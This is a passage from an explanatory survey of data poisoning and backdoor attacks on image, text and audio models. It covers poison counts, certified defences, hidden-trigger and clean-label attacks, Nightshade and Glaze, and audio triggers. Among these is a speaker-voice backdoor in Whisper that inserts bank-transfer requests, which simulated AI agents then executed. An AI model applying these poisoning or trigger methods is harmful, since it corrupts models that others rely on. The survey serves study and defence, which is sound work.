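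The count may matter more when a trigger is involved because clean items don't contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence against the planted rule. When a bias has no trigger, clean items of the same kind pull the model back towards normal behaviour. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models on concise answers written by another model that they had told to favour a target such as Catholicism. They first filtered out open references to the target. A set with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so success followed the share of poisoned answers rather than the count.

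Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label "7". The classifier then labelled 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, although those digits had never carried the patch in training. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

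Clarke and colleagues explain this by contrast. If every example of a task carries the trigger, the model cannot tell whether the task or the trigger accounts for the odd answers. Clean examples of the same task show that it must be the trigger. Their simple regression model expresses the strength of the backdoor, as a fraction of its full effect, in terms of m poisoned and k closely matching clean examples:

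strength = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + k))

The constants a and c describe how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. They act like extra clean examples, a of the task and c of the trigger. If we set a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3% of the full effect, and adding 100,000 clean examples raises this to 76%. With 500 poisoned examples, the effect can't exceed 25%, however much clean data is added. The formula thus includes a minimum number of poisoned examples, but it doesn't account for Clarke and colleagues' finding that more clean data weakened the backdoor again once a training batch contained less than one poisoned example on average.

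### Defences that count items and ignore changes

If the number of poisoned items decides whether an attack works, a defence can aim to tolerate a certain number of them without finding them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by splitting the training set among many models that vote on each answer. A hash of each item, here the sum of an image's pixel values, determines which model trains on it. Adding or removing one item therefore affects only one model and at most one vote.

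Suppose 1,200 models classify an image, and 800 vote for "7" and 300 for "1". Each item added to the training data can move at most one vote from "7" to "1", which narrows the gap of 500 by two. The answer therefore stays "7" with up to 249 added items, and a 250th could at most produce a tie. Altering an existing item counts as one removal and one addition, because its hash may change and send it to another model, so the guarantee covers about half as many altered items.

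The guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the hidden perturbation, so it holds whether the attacker changes one pixel or replaces the whole picture. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool the same models trained without poison.

Levine and Feizi measured how many additions or removals the answers for at least half of the test images could withstand.

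| Dataset | Training images | Models | Guaranteed additions or removals | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from a small part of the data. Each digit model trained on 20 images and was right only about half the time on its own. For the photographs, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 lowered accuracy to 55.7% and reduced the guarantee to 5, because weaker models agree less often. The guarantee can never exceed half the number of models.

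The guarantees are stronger if the defender trusts the pictures and doubts only the labels. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the pictures, and only the labels have to be split among the models. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's method had 89% accuracy in this setting and guaranteed its answers for half of the test images against 392 flipped labels.

Training many models need not take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi made each model narrower as the number of models grew and tested the method on 1.28 million small images in 1,000 categories. Training 16 models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large one. However, classifying 50,000 images took up to eight times as long. Sixteen models can also guarantee an answer against at most eight additions to the training data.

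Better voting schemes improve these figures somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by using each item in several models. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) implies that splitting and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the individual models learn from as few examples as possible. The number of useful models is then roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If a task takes 1,000 examples to learn and 50,000 are available, the defence can use about 50 models and guarantee protection against at most 25 added examples.

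Guaranteed protection against the 250-document attack of Souly and colleagues would require at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. Splitting the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens among them would give each 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, 1/500 the size of the one they would replace.

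## Images: many numbers, each with a little slack

A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. Each number has only a level or two of slack, but together they can hide far more bits than an attack needs.

### Half a million bits

Engineers often measure how close a changed image is to the original by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. It depends only on the root-mean-square error, a kind of average of the changes to the individual values:

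PSNR = 20 log₁₀ (255 / error)

At 45 dB the error is 1.43 brightness levels. *We Can Hide More Bits* (Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes changes above 40 dB as relatively imperceptible.

Suppose an inspector accepts every version of the picture at 45 dB or better. To count these versions, treat each one as a point with 196,608 coordinates. The accepted versions then fill a ball around the original, and their number is close to the ball's volume. With this many dimensions, the volume gives

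bits per value ≈ log₂ (4.13 × error)

where 4.13 is √(2πe). An error of 1.43 levels gives 2.57 bits per value, as if each value could take any of about six levels. The whole picture then has a budget of roughly 500,000 bits. Raising the required PSNR by 6 dB halves the permitted error and costs one bit per value, or nearly 200,000 bits.

Petrov and colleagues arrive at the same total for a plain grey picture. Real photographs can hold somewhat less, because values at the limits, 0 and 255, can change in only one direction. In the worst case this removes one bit per value, leaving about 308,000 bits. Petrov and colleagues estimate that a further 10,000 bits or so are lost if the receiver has to read the hidden message without seeing the original.

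They also built a simple scheme to test whether such figures are achievable in practice. At 42 dB, it lets each pixel of a greyscale image change by up to two levels in either direction, which gives five options, or 2.32 bits per pixel. The scheme stored 456,509 bits, about three quarters of the theoretical maximum at that quality, and recovered all of them.

PSNR only roughly predicts whether a person would notice the changes to an image. Because it averages over the whole picture, a 45 dB limit would allow eight black pixels in the middle of a grey sky, as long as nothing else changed. Such versions are a negligible share of those the limit allows, since nearly all of the allowed versions have changes spread out like fine noise. But like ε, PSNR doesn't account for whether the changes fall on smooth or textured areas.

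An image can hide far fewer bits from a statistical test than its PSNR suggests. Planolles, Chaumont and Comby trained a detector that did clearly better than guessing on images of this width and height that carried only about 26,000 hidden bits.

### What compression and cropping cost

Invisible watermarks, which record where a picture came from, must survive ordinary editing. Most current methods store 100 to 200 bits. Video Seal, the method that Petrov and colleagues started from, stores 256 bits. Their enlarged version stores 1,024 bits at about 45 dB, which is 0.2% of the 500,000 bits calculated above.

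Editing reduces capacity because it makes different images identical. If someone may keep any quarter of the picture and discard the rest, each quarter has to contain the whole message. The limit is then the capacity of the 49,152 values in one quarter, about 126,000 bits. Enlarging that quarter to the original size doesn't restore what the crop removed.

JPEG compression splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. At ordinary quality settings, the steps range from about five units to several dozen. Random changes of 1.43 levels per pixel alter each pattern's strength by about 1.43 units, which is usually too little to change the rounded value, so rounding removes most of the differences between altered versions.

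Petrov and colleagues calculated how many bits hidden in a 256 by 256 pixel colour image, at 42 dB, can survive each of several edits. They used a simplified version of JPEG that is easier to analyse.

| Edit | Bits that can survive, at least |
|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 602,353 |
| JPEG at quality 10 (very strong compression) | 26,757 |
| Mildest of three crops | 20,958 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 16,401 |
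| Most severe of three crops | 904 |

The flip doesn't reduce capacity, because it only rearranges the pixels, so different images stay different. The other figures are deliberately low. By a less strict estimate, even the most severe crop leaves almost 100,000 bits.

The need to survive editing doesn't fully explain why watermarks carry so little. When Petrov and colleagues retrained Video Seal on a single grey picture, without requiring the watermark to survive editing, it learned to store 512 bits but failed at 1,024. A much simpler linear model stored 2,048 bits in the same test. They conclude that current networks use the available space badly, so 1,024 bits is unlikely to be the limit.

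A backdoor trigger needs only about 20 bits, so compression and cropping can destroy most of an image's capacity for hidden signal and still leave enough for an attack. But they can stop a particular attack if they remove the changes it depends on.

### What people notice

Papers on poisoning usually limit changes by ε rather than PSNR. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested which values of ε produce changes that people can see. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them ten photographs of birds in five versions, for a total of 50 pictures. One version was unchanged, and the others had changes of up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels, calculated to fool an image classifier. Participants said whether each picture had been altered.

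The table compares the results with the budget of a 256-by-256-pixel picture, assuming an inspector accepts every combination of changes within ε. The bird pictures were slightly smaller, at 224 by 224 pixels.

| ε | Options per value | Budget | Lowest possible PSNR | Did participants notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 3 | 312,000 bits | 48 dB | Mostly not |
| 2/255 | 5 | 457,000 bits | 42 dB | Mostly not |
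| 4/255 | 9 | 623,000 bits | 36 dB | More than half the time |
| 8/255 | 17 | 804,000 bits | 30 dB | More than 80% of the time |
| 16/255 | 33 | 992,000 bits | 24 dB | Not tested |

Many poisoning experiments use 8/255 or 16/255, and researchers often call the changes imperceptible. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) use that word for a family of attacks they mostly test at 16/255, though they acknowledge elsewhere that an annotator would find changes of that size easier to detect. In the bird test, most people could see changes half as large.

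The test made detection easier than it would be in ordinary annotation work, though. The instructions showed participants examples of altered and unaltered pictures, and participants saw every bird five times, so they could compare the versions from memory. Four out of five pictures were altered, whereas an annotator who labels birds may see one poisoned picture in thousands and has no reason to examine its texture. The 80% figure therefore applies to people who are looking for alterations, and it comes from one kind of change on one kind of photograph. The limit may be different for the tiny pictures used in many poisoning experiments.

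An attacker who limits changes to 2/255 to avoid a suspicious inspector keeps more than half of the bits available at 8/255, but the pattern is only a quarter as strong. Because the combined signal is s√m, the attacker needs 16 times as many poisoned images to reach the same total.

### Why a model can learn what nobody sees

A model can learn from a change too faint for people to see. Suppose pictures of cats and dogs differ by a fixed pattern that makes some values slightly brighter and others slightly darker. The pattern has a strength of +0.5 levels in cats and −0.5 in dogs. If each value also varies by about 20 levels from one picture to the next, nobody could see the pattern. But a classifier can combine all 196,608 values, which reduces the random variation to 20/√196,608, or about 0.045 levels. The pattern's strength is 11 times that, so the classifier would almost never be wrong.

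Changing each value by one level along the pattern turns +0.5 into −0.5, and the classifier then labels the image a dog, although a person still sees a cat. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other, so real patterns of this kind are less reliable than the imaginary one.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary datasets are full of such patterns. They define a feature as any number that can be computed from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if that correlation survives the most damaging change to the image within a set limit. Standard training rewards a model for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust. Shapes such as ears and tails are mostly robust, but many faint patterns that people don't see are useful without being robust.

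Their main experiment used the small photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten categories. They chose a random category for each photograph, changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned the photograph to that category, and then used the category as its new label. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "ship". A new model trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

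A stricter version ruled out help from visible features by giving every picture in a category the same wrong label. All dogs, for example, were labeled as horses. A model that learned from visible shapes would mislabel ordinary photographs. The trained model still labeled 43.7% of them correctly, so much of what it learned must have come from the faint changes.

Ilyas and colleagues also found that models of different designs learn similar faint features. This matters for poisoning because attackers usually have to prepare their images on their own model.

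Some changes that fool a classifier exploit a quirk of that one model. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2019 experiments with similar results, but found that many successful changes at small ε had little effect on other models of the same design. A model trained on changes chosen for this property didn't learn to classify ordinary photographs. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, about 86% of the images with these changes went back to their original category, compared with under 5% of ordinary adversarial images. An attacker who wants to influence someone else's model therefore needs changes that correspond to features of the data, and these generally require a larger ε.

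In principle, a defender could rewrite the training images so that only robust features remain. Ilyas and colleagues tried this, guided by a model already trained to resist small changes, and ordinary training on the rewritten images produced a more resistant model. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the resulting model was right only 2.0% of the time under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a model trained directly to resist such attacks. By their measurements, the rewritten images still contained non-robust features.

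### Clean-label poisons and hidden triggers

In the experiment with random labels, anyone could see that the labels were wrong. Clean-label poisons keep the correct labels and change only the picture.

In several recent attacks, the attacker works out which change to the model would cause the desired mistake, then alters some correctly labelled pictures so that training on them pushes the model in a similar direction. One aim is to make the model misclassify a single chosen photograph, and the altered pictures may then have no visible connection to it.

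The same technique can plant a backdoor with a hidden trigger. The trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears only on pictures the attacker shows the finished model. None of the poisoned training images contains it, so searching the training set cannot reveal it.

Earlier attacks of this kind started from randomly chosen photographs and often needed several hundred poisoned images. Souri and colleagues instead generated starting images with a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a picture. They steered it towards pictures that looked like ordinary members of a category but were already close to effective poisons, then applied the usual small changes. The table shows their success rates on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images, 0.1% of the training set. The earlier methods are Witches' Brew for single photographs and Sleeper Agent for backdoors.

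| ε | Single photograph, earlier method | Single photograph, generated images | Backdoor, earlier method | Backdoor, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0% | 10% | 6.9% | 12.9% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 40% | 13.6% | 25.6% |
| 16/255 | 20% | 70% | 29.1% | 47.7% |

Both attacks succeed much less often as the permitted change shrinks. At 8/255, a change most people in the bird test noticed, they usually fail on these small pictures. Larger pictures are more vulnerable. On ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, 50 generated images at 8/255 made the model misclassify the chosen photograph in 40% of trials, despite being only 0.004% of the data. One likely reason is that an ImageNet photograph, at the usual training size, has about 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the same ε allows a stronger signal.

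These figures are for an attacker who knows the design of the victim's model. When Souri and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 backdoor on three other designs, average success at 16/255 fell from 47.7% to 21.4%. Defences also helped, but none they tested stopped the attacks completely. The most effective, which removes images whose internal representation in a trained model is unusual, reduced the backdoor's success to 16.2% and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

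ε is also a less meaningful measure of what is hidden when the images are generated. In this study it limits only the final change to a synthetic picture whose original nobody else has. An inspector can't compare the two, so the attacker can choose from all ordinary-looking pictures, a much larger set than those within ε of the original.

Annotators put 96.8% of the generated starting images in the intended category, compared with 93% of real photographs. This shows that the labels were right, but the annotators weren't looking for signs of tampering and saw the images before the final changes.

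### Glaze and Nightshade

The best-known uses of hidden changes to training images are protective. Glaze and Nightshade, two free tools from the University of Chicago, let artists alter their pictures before publishing them. The changes are meant to interfere with AI models that train on the pictures without permission. By June 2025 people had downloaded the tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025).

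Glaze is meant to stop people from copying an artist's style. A copyist typically fine-tunes an existing image generator on 10 to 20 of the artist's pictures. Glaze changes each picture so that it looks almost the same to people but appears to the model to be in a different style. For example, a realistic charcoal portrait might look to the model like an abstract painting. According to the Glaze website, the changes are easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, where there is less room to hide them.

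*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) attacks a whole concept in an image generator. For example, it altered photographs of dogs until a generator's internal representation of them resembled that of cats. The captions still mentioned dogs, so these were clean-label poisons. With about 100 such images in the training data, a request for a dog produced a cat.

A small number of poisoned images can matter because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. Shan and colleagues examined 600 million captioned images and found that more than 92% of the concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions. In a model they trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed grew in proportion to the number of clean images related to the concept, averaging 2% of that number. This fits the pattern for attacks without a trigger, where the share of poisoned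 examples matters more than the count.

Existing models that the researchers updated with new data were more vulnerable than this percentage suggests. Those models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 images per concept, yet around 100 poisoned ones in the update were enough. The recent training presumably outweighed the earlier training. Shan and colleagues also disabled one generator almost completely by poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each. But those 25,000 images made up a fifth of the new data, because the update included only 100,000 clean ones.

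Nightshade limits changes by LPIPS rather than ε. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person. Shan and colleagues describe the altered images as visually identical to the originals, but their 185 human raters judged the pictures that poisoned models produced, not whether the poisoned training images looked altered.

Several filters missed most of the poison. One common filter scores how well a picture matches its caption. With a threshold that also rejected 10% of clean data, it caught 89% of plainly mislabelled pictures but only 47% of Nightshade's. Removing the detected images lowered the attack's success by less than four percentage points, because enough poison remained. Writing new captions automatically didn't help much, since the captioning model usually still recognised the dog. The attack in *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on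 Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* also keeps pictures and captions consistent, and adds a trigger to the text.

### Removing the changes

Model builders can normalise every image before training, which may erase small changes. *Glaze* (2023), which introduced the tool of that name, reported that transforming the images did not defeat the tool.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, came to the opposite conclusion. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned an image generator on 18 protected pictures, with and without processing them first, and compared its output with that of a generator fine-tuned on unprotected originals. Five people judged each pair of results. If they preferred each result 50% of the time, the protection had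 no remaining effect.

The most effective processing used an upscaling model, which enlarges a picture and fills in fine detail by guessing. With it, the median rate was above 40% for all three tools. Even without processing, people preferred 30% of the pictures made from Glaze-protected art, just because Hönig and colleagues used a different fine-tuning program from the one in the original tests. From the original Glaze results, they calculated a rate of at most 10%.

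The makers of Glaze confirmed that the upscaling method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and they released version 2.1 with stronger protection. They argued that the method often damages the picture, especially faces, detailed textures and high-contrast art, so someone copying the style loses more of it as they remove more of the protection. In the user study, though, the results were close to those from unprotected art in both style and overall quality.

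The two teams also disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues warn that it may persuade artists to publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. An artist can't recall a picture once someone has downloaded it, so any removal method developed later can be tried on it. The makers of Glaze compare their tool to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and say that most artists understand the risk. Newer removal methods have since appeared, and *GLEAN* (2024) reports promising results against Glaze 2.1.

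Like artists, poisoners are at a disadvantage because they have to commit to their changes before knowing how the model's builders will process the data. This helps anyone defending a training set. But the builders don't know which images are poisoned, so they have to process all of them. Running an upscaling model on hundreds of millions of pictures would be expensive and could remove fine detail from the clean ones.

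Detecting the altered images first would avoid much of this. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) detected 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones. LightShed also estimates the change that the tool made to each image and subtracts it, as *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. Shan and colleagues had argued that if a filter found the poisoned images, model builders would leave them out of training, as the artists wanted. Repair undermines that argument, because builders could train on the repaired images instead.

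The earlier filters looked for poison in general, whereas LightShed learned the characteristics of particular tools. This was possible because the tools are public, so Foerster and colleagues could produce as many altered pictures as they liked. The makers of Glaze keep its code closed to make such countermeasures harder, but anyone can run the program on a picture and compare the result with the original. Defenders would not have such examples from a malicious attacker who kept the method private.

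## Audio: what the ear masks and what it cannot hear

A digital recording consists of samples, numbers that give the air pressure at a microphone at regular intervals. Speech datasets commonly have 16,000 samples per second (16 kHz), each with one of 65,536 levels. One second of speech therefore contains far fewer numbers than a small photograph, but each number can change more without a listener noticing, because loud sounds hide quieter ones and some recordings include frequencies that nobody can hear.

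### The masking threshold

A person who can hear a faint tone in silence will miss it while a louder tone of similar pitch is playing. A loud sound also hides quieter sounds that closely follow it, and even some that come a few milliseconds before it. Researchers call this masking. The masking threshold is the highest level at which an added sound stays inaudible, given the rest of the recording, and it varies with frequency and from moment to moment.

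MP3 compression saves space by discarding detail below this threshold. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues used the same thresholds to hide commands in recordings (*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, 2018). The commands fooled a speech recogniser in up to 98% of cases, while listeners understood only the original words. The attack targeted a model that was already trained, but a poisoner can hide signals in training audio the same way.

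A fixed limit ε on the change to each sample would allow as much noise in a pause between words as in a shout. Listeners would hear the noise in the pause, while the shout could hide much more. Schönherr and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on speech recognisers for borrowing its limit from work on images, because that limit ignores how people hear.

How much hidden signal a recording can carry at inaudible frequencies depends on its sampling rate, because it can contain only frequencies below half that rate. At 44.1 kHz, the rate used for CDs, a recording can include tones up to about 22 kHz, while people hear almost nothing above 20 kHz. A recording sampled at 16 kHz stops at 8 kHz, well within the range of hearing, so it cannot contain ultrasound.

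### 86,000 bits in one second

Suppose a listener accepts every version of a one-second recording in which the added noise has a root-mean-square strength of 10 levels. The formula used for images then gives log₂ (4.13 × 10), or about 5.4 bits per sample, which comes to about 86,000 bits for 16,000 samples. Six seconds of speech would have roughly the same bit budget as the 256-by-256-pixel photograph at 45 dB.

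Whether a listener hears noise of 10 levels depends on the recording. The signal-to-noise ratio measures, in decibels, how much stronger the recording is than the noise. The table shows this ratio for recordings of different strengths, and the budget if the listener accepts any noise at least 30 dB weaker than the recording.

| Strength of recording (levels) | Ratio with noise of 10 levels | Budget per second at 30 dB |
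|---|---|---|
| 3,160 | 50 dB | 139,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 40 dB | 112,000 bits |
| 316 | 30 dB | 86,000 bits |
| 100 | 20 dB | 59,000 bits |

In the quietest of these recordings, noise of 10 levels is only 20 dB weaker than the speech, and many people would notice it. The 86,000-bit figure is therefore an illustration for a moderately loud recording. Like PSNR, it doesn't account for where the noise falls.

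Audio watermarks that must survive compression and editing carry far less, typically a few dozen bits per second. Even 50 bits is less than a thousandth of 86,000, but it would be enough for a 20-bit trigger. *Bloodroot* (2025) uses audio watermarks as triggers.

### Ultrasonic triggers

In *Can You Hear It?* (2021), Koffas, Conti and colleagues added a 21 kHz tone as a trigger to one-second recordings of single words, such as "left" and "off". They resampled the recordings from 16 to 44.1 kHz so that they could contain the tone, and labelled all the poisoned clips as one chosen word. Poisoning less than 1% of the training data was enough for attack success rates of up to 100%.

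In most of their tests, Koffas and colleagues poisoned at most 80 clips, which was 0.59% of the training data for ten words and 0.21% for thirty. Longer tones needed fewer clips. For a small network, tones of a quarter of a second or more worked well with 20 poisoned clips, while tones shorter than a tenth of a second worked much better with 80 than with 20. This fits the trade-off between the strength of a signal and the number of items that carry it. A network with a different design was harder to poison.

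The tone is inaudible, but anyone who heard the word "left" in a clip labelled "off" would notice that the label was wrong. The tone is also easy to see in a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time. It would stand out especially in this dataset because the original recordings contained nothing above 8 kHz.

Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that the attack fails if a system samples sound at less than about 40 kHz, and that speech recognition usually uses 16 kHz. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, could also stop it. The threat is more realistic for tasks such as sorting music by genre, which need higher sampling rates.

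### What listeners noticed

An attacker who can't use ultrasound has to keep the trigger quiet. *FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a faint artificial sound lasting half a second or slightly longer. The researchers added it only to recordings of the target word, so the labels stayed correct, and adjusted its volume to each recording. With the trigger 30 dB weaker than the speech, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on English commands and 98.3% on Persian football terms.

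This clean-label attack used far more poisoned data than the ultrasonic one. By default, Lan and colleagues altered 70% of the target word's recordings, or roughly 7% of a dataset with ten words. The attack's success rate stayed above 80% when they altered a much smaller share of the word's recordings.

To find out whether people would notice, the researchers recruited 20 volunteers, ten men and ten women, through a campus forum and explained backdoor attacks to them. Each volunteer heard 100 clips and rated each one "clean", "suspicious" or "unsure". No volunteer heard two versions of the same clip.

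| Clips | Number heard by each volunteer | Judged clean |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 70 | 78.4% |
| Trigger 40 dB weaker than speech | 10 | 72% |
| Trigger 30 dB weaker | 10 | 68% |
| Trigger 20 dB weaker | 10 | 32% |

If reviewers removed every clip they did not judge clean, at 30 dB they would catch 32% of the poisoned clips but also throw away 22% of the clean ones, so their judgements would be of little use. At 20 dB they would catch 68% of the poisoned ones. As in the test with bird photographs, the volunteers were looking for tampering, and 30% of the clips were poisoned. With only 20 volunteers and ten clips at each volume, the small difference between 30 and 40 dB may be due to chance.

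A second test with the same design included older attacks that used a whistle as the trigger. The volunteers judged fewer than 20% of those clips clean and were unsure about nearly half. Lan and colleagues suggest that a whistle, though an ordinary sound, attracts attention when it keeps recurring.

Making the trigger quieter also makes it harder to learn. The attack's success began to fall when the trigger was more than 30 dB weaker than the speech. When the trigger was 50 dB weaker, success dropped sharply on the Persian recordings, which had more background noise, but not on the English ones. Background noise that keeps listeners from hearing a trigger can therefore also keep the model from learning it.

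A person can check a photograph at a glance, but listening to a recording takes as long as the recording lasts. A reviewer would need two and a half working weeks to hear 100 hours of speech once.

### Triggers that sound ordinary

Attackers can also use audible changes to a voice's pitch, speed or timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different at the same pitch. A listener who has never heard the original has no reason to suspect a change. The words stay the same, so these changes fit the semantic budget.

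This budget is much smaller than 86,000 bits. Suppose an attacker can choose from 1,000 voices, 15 pitches, 10 speeds and 7 emotional tones. That gives 1,050,000 versions, or 20 bits for the whole recording, however long it is. But a trigger needs only about that many bits, and in experiments a single property has often been enough.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two such triggers in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, poisoning 1% of the training data. One raised the pitch of the whole recording by five semitones, nearly half an octave, and added a brief high-pitched sound where the speech was loudest and would mask it. The other converted the recording to a different person's voice. Both attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time across four types of model and two versions of the dataset.

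Ten listeners judged whether five clips from each attack sounded natural, giving 50 judgements per attack. They judged the clips with raised pitch natural 49 times out of 50 (98%) and the clips with a changed voice natural every time. They judged none of the clips from three earlier attacks with audible triggers natural.

In a separate test, Cai and colleagues changed the pitch without adding the sound. The models learned larger pitch changes more easily.

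| Rise in pitch | Success rate across four types of model |
|---|---|
| 1 semitone | 5–38% |
| 3 semitones | 46–79% |
| 5 semitones | 73–86% |
| 7 semitones | 82–89% |

Here too, the shifts can't be very large, or listeners would notice that the voice is distorted. These tests also used incorrect labels. When Cai and colleagues altered only recordings of the target word and kept the correct labels, poisoning 9% of the data, the attacks succeeded on average 81% of the time for pitch and 73% for voice.

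*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes other attacks that use rhythm, emotional tone or the echo of a particular room. *Hidden in the Noise* (2025) found that changes in volume were ineffective as triggers for audio language models, which take sound as input and respond in text or speech. One likely reason is that many audio models first adjust every recording to the same loudness.

### A speaker's own voice

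In October 2026, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues showed in *You Are the Trigger* that a person's unaltered voice can trigger a backdoor. The backdoor responds whenever that person speaks, so the attacker adds nothing to the recordings given to the finished model. They tested it on the speech recognisers Whisper and Parakeet and on Qwen audio language models. The planted behaviour was to replace whatever the person said with a fixed phrase.

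When the target was the actor Judi Dench, her voice triggered the backdoor in 90.2% of new recordings on a medium-sized Whisper model and 97.0% on Parakeet. Other speakers triggered it in at most 1.7% of recordings. The training used only two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech. Success rates for four other actors on Whisper were lower, between 50% and 68%, and people with similar voices sometimes triggered the backdoor by accident.

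This attacker controls the fine-tuning as well as the data. Krčo and colleagues first trained the models to recognise speakers, then taught them the planted response. Without the first stage, the backdoor in Whisper still worked about 85% of the time, but the model made more mistakes on ordinary speech. Even this version used a carefully balanced mixture that repeated the poisoned recordings many times. Someone who can only upload recordings to the web would have much less control.

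They also planted a backdoor that made Whisper add a request for a bank transfer to its transcripts. Whisper did this for 93% of the target's recordings. When AI agents in a simulated bank received samples of these transcripts, they made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the agent. Someone who read only the transcript would see the request but not what had triggered it.

Inspecting the training data does not help if the attacker alters the model directly. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) altered general-purpose audio models that other developers adapt to their own tasks. Everyday sounds such as a siren or a barking dog then made the adapted models perform badly.

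### What processing removes

Normalising recordings before training removes some triggers completely and leaves others almost unchanged. The table shows the expected effect of each normalisation step, based on how the step works.

| Step | What it removes | Triggers that should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling to 16 kHz | Everything above 8 kHz | All triggers in the range of speech |
| Limiting sound to the telephone band | Everything outside about 300–3,400 Hz | Rhythm, speed and much of the pitch pattern |
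| Adjusting volume | Differences in overall loudness | Everything except volume |
| Conversion to a spectrogram | Fine timing within each short window | Pitch, timbre, rhythm and many added sounds |
| Conversion to audio tokens | Much of the fine detail | Properties that the tokens still describe |
| Speaking the transcript in a new voice | Nearly everything except the words | Triggers in the wording |

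A very compact spectrogram can still preserve a trigger. Lan and colleagues gave their models 13 numbers for each short window of audio, or roughly 400 numbers per second instead of 16,000. Their attack succeeded nearly every time because they had designed the trigger using the same kind of conversion from audio to spectrogram.

Filtering may also leave part of a trigger behind. Cai and colleagues tested their raised-pitch backdoor on recordings without the added high-pitched sound, as if a filter had removed it. The backdoor still worked 65% of the time on one version of the dataset and 71% on the other, because the models had also learned to respond to the raised pitch.

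The speaker trigger is similarly hard to remove. In Krčo and colleagues' tests on the medium-sized Whisper model, its success rate fell from 90.2% to 81.4% with added noise and to 83.5% with moderate echo. Limiting the sound to the telephone band reduced it to 53.2%, but results varied greatly between training runs. Transcribing the speech and generating it again in another voice nearly eliminated the backdoor, unless the attacker had prepared for this during training. These tests changed the recordings given to the finished model, so they are only indirect evidence about cleaning training data.

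Many audio language models convert sound into tokens, each chosen from a fixed list. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways to make them. The tokens can come from a neural codec, which is a network that compresses and reconstructs sound, or from grouping similar sounds after another network has analysed them. Codecs can use very few bits. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) covers one that runs at around 1,000 bits per second and another that goes as low as 8,000.

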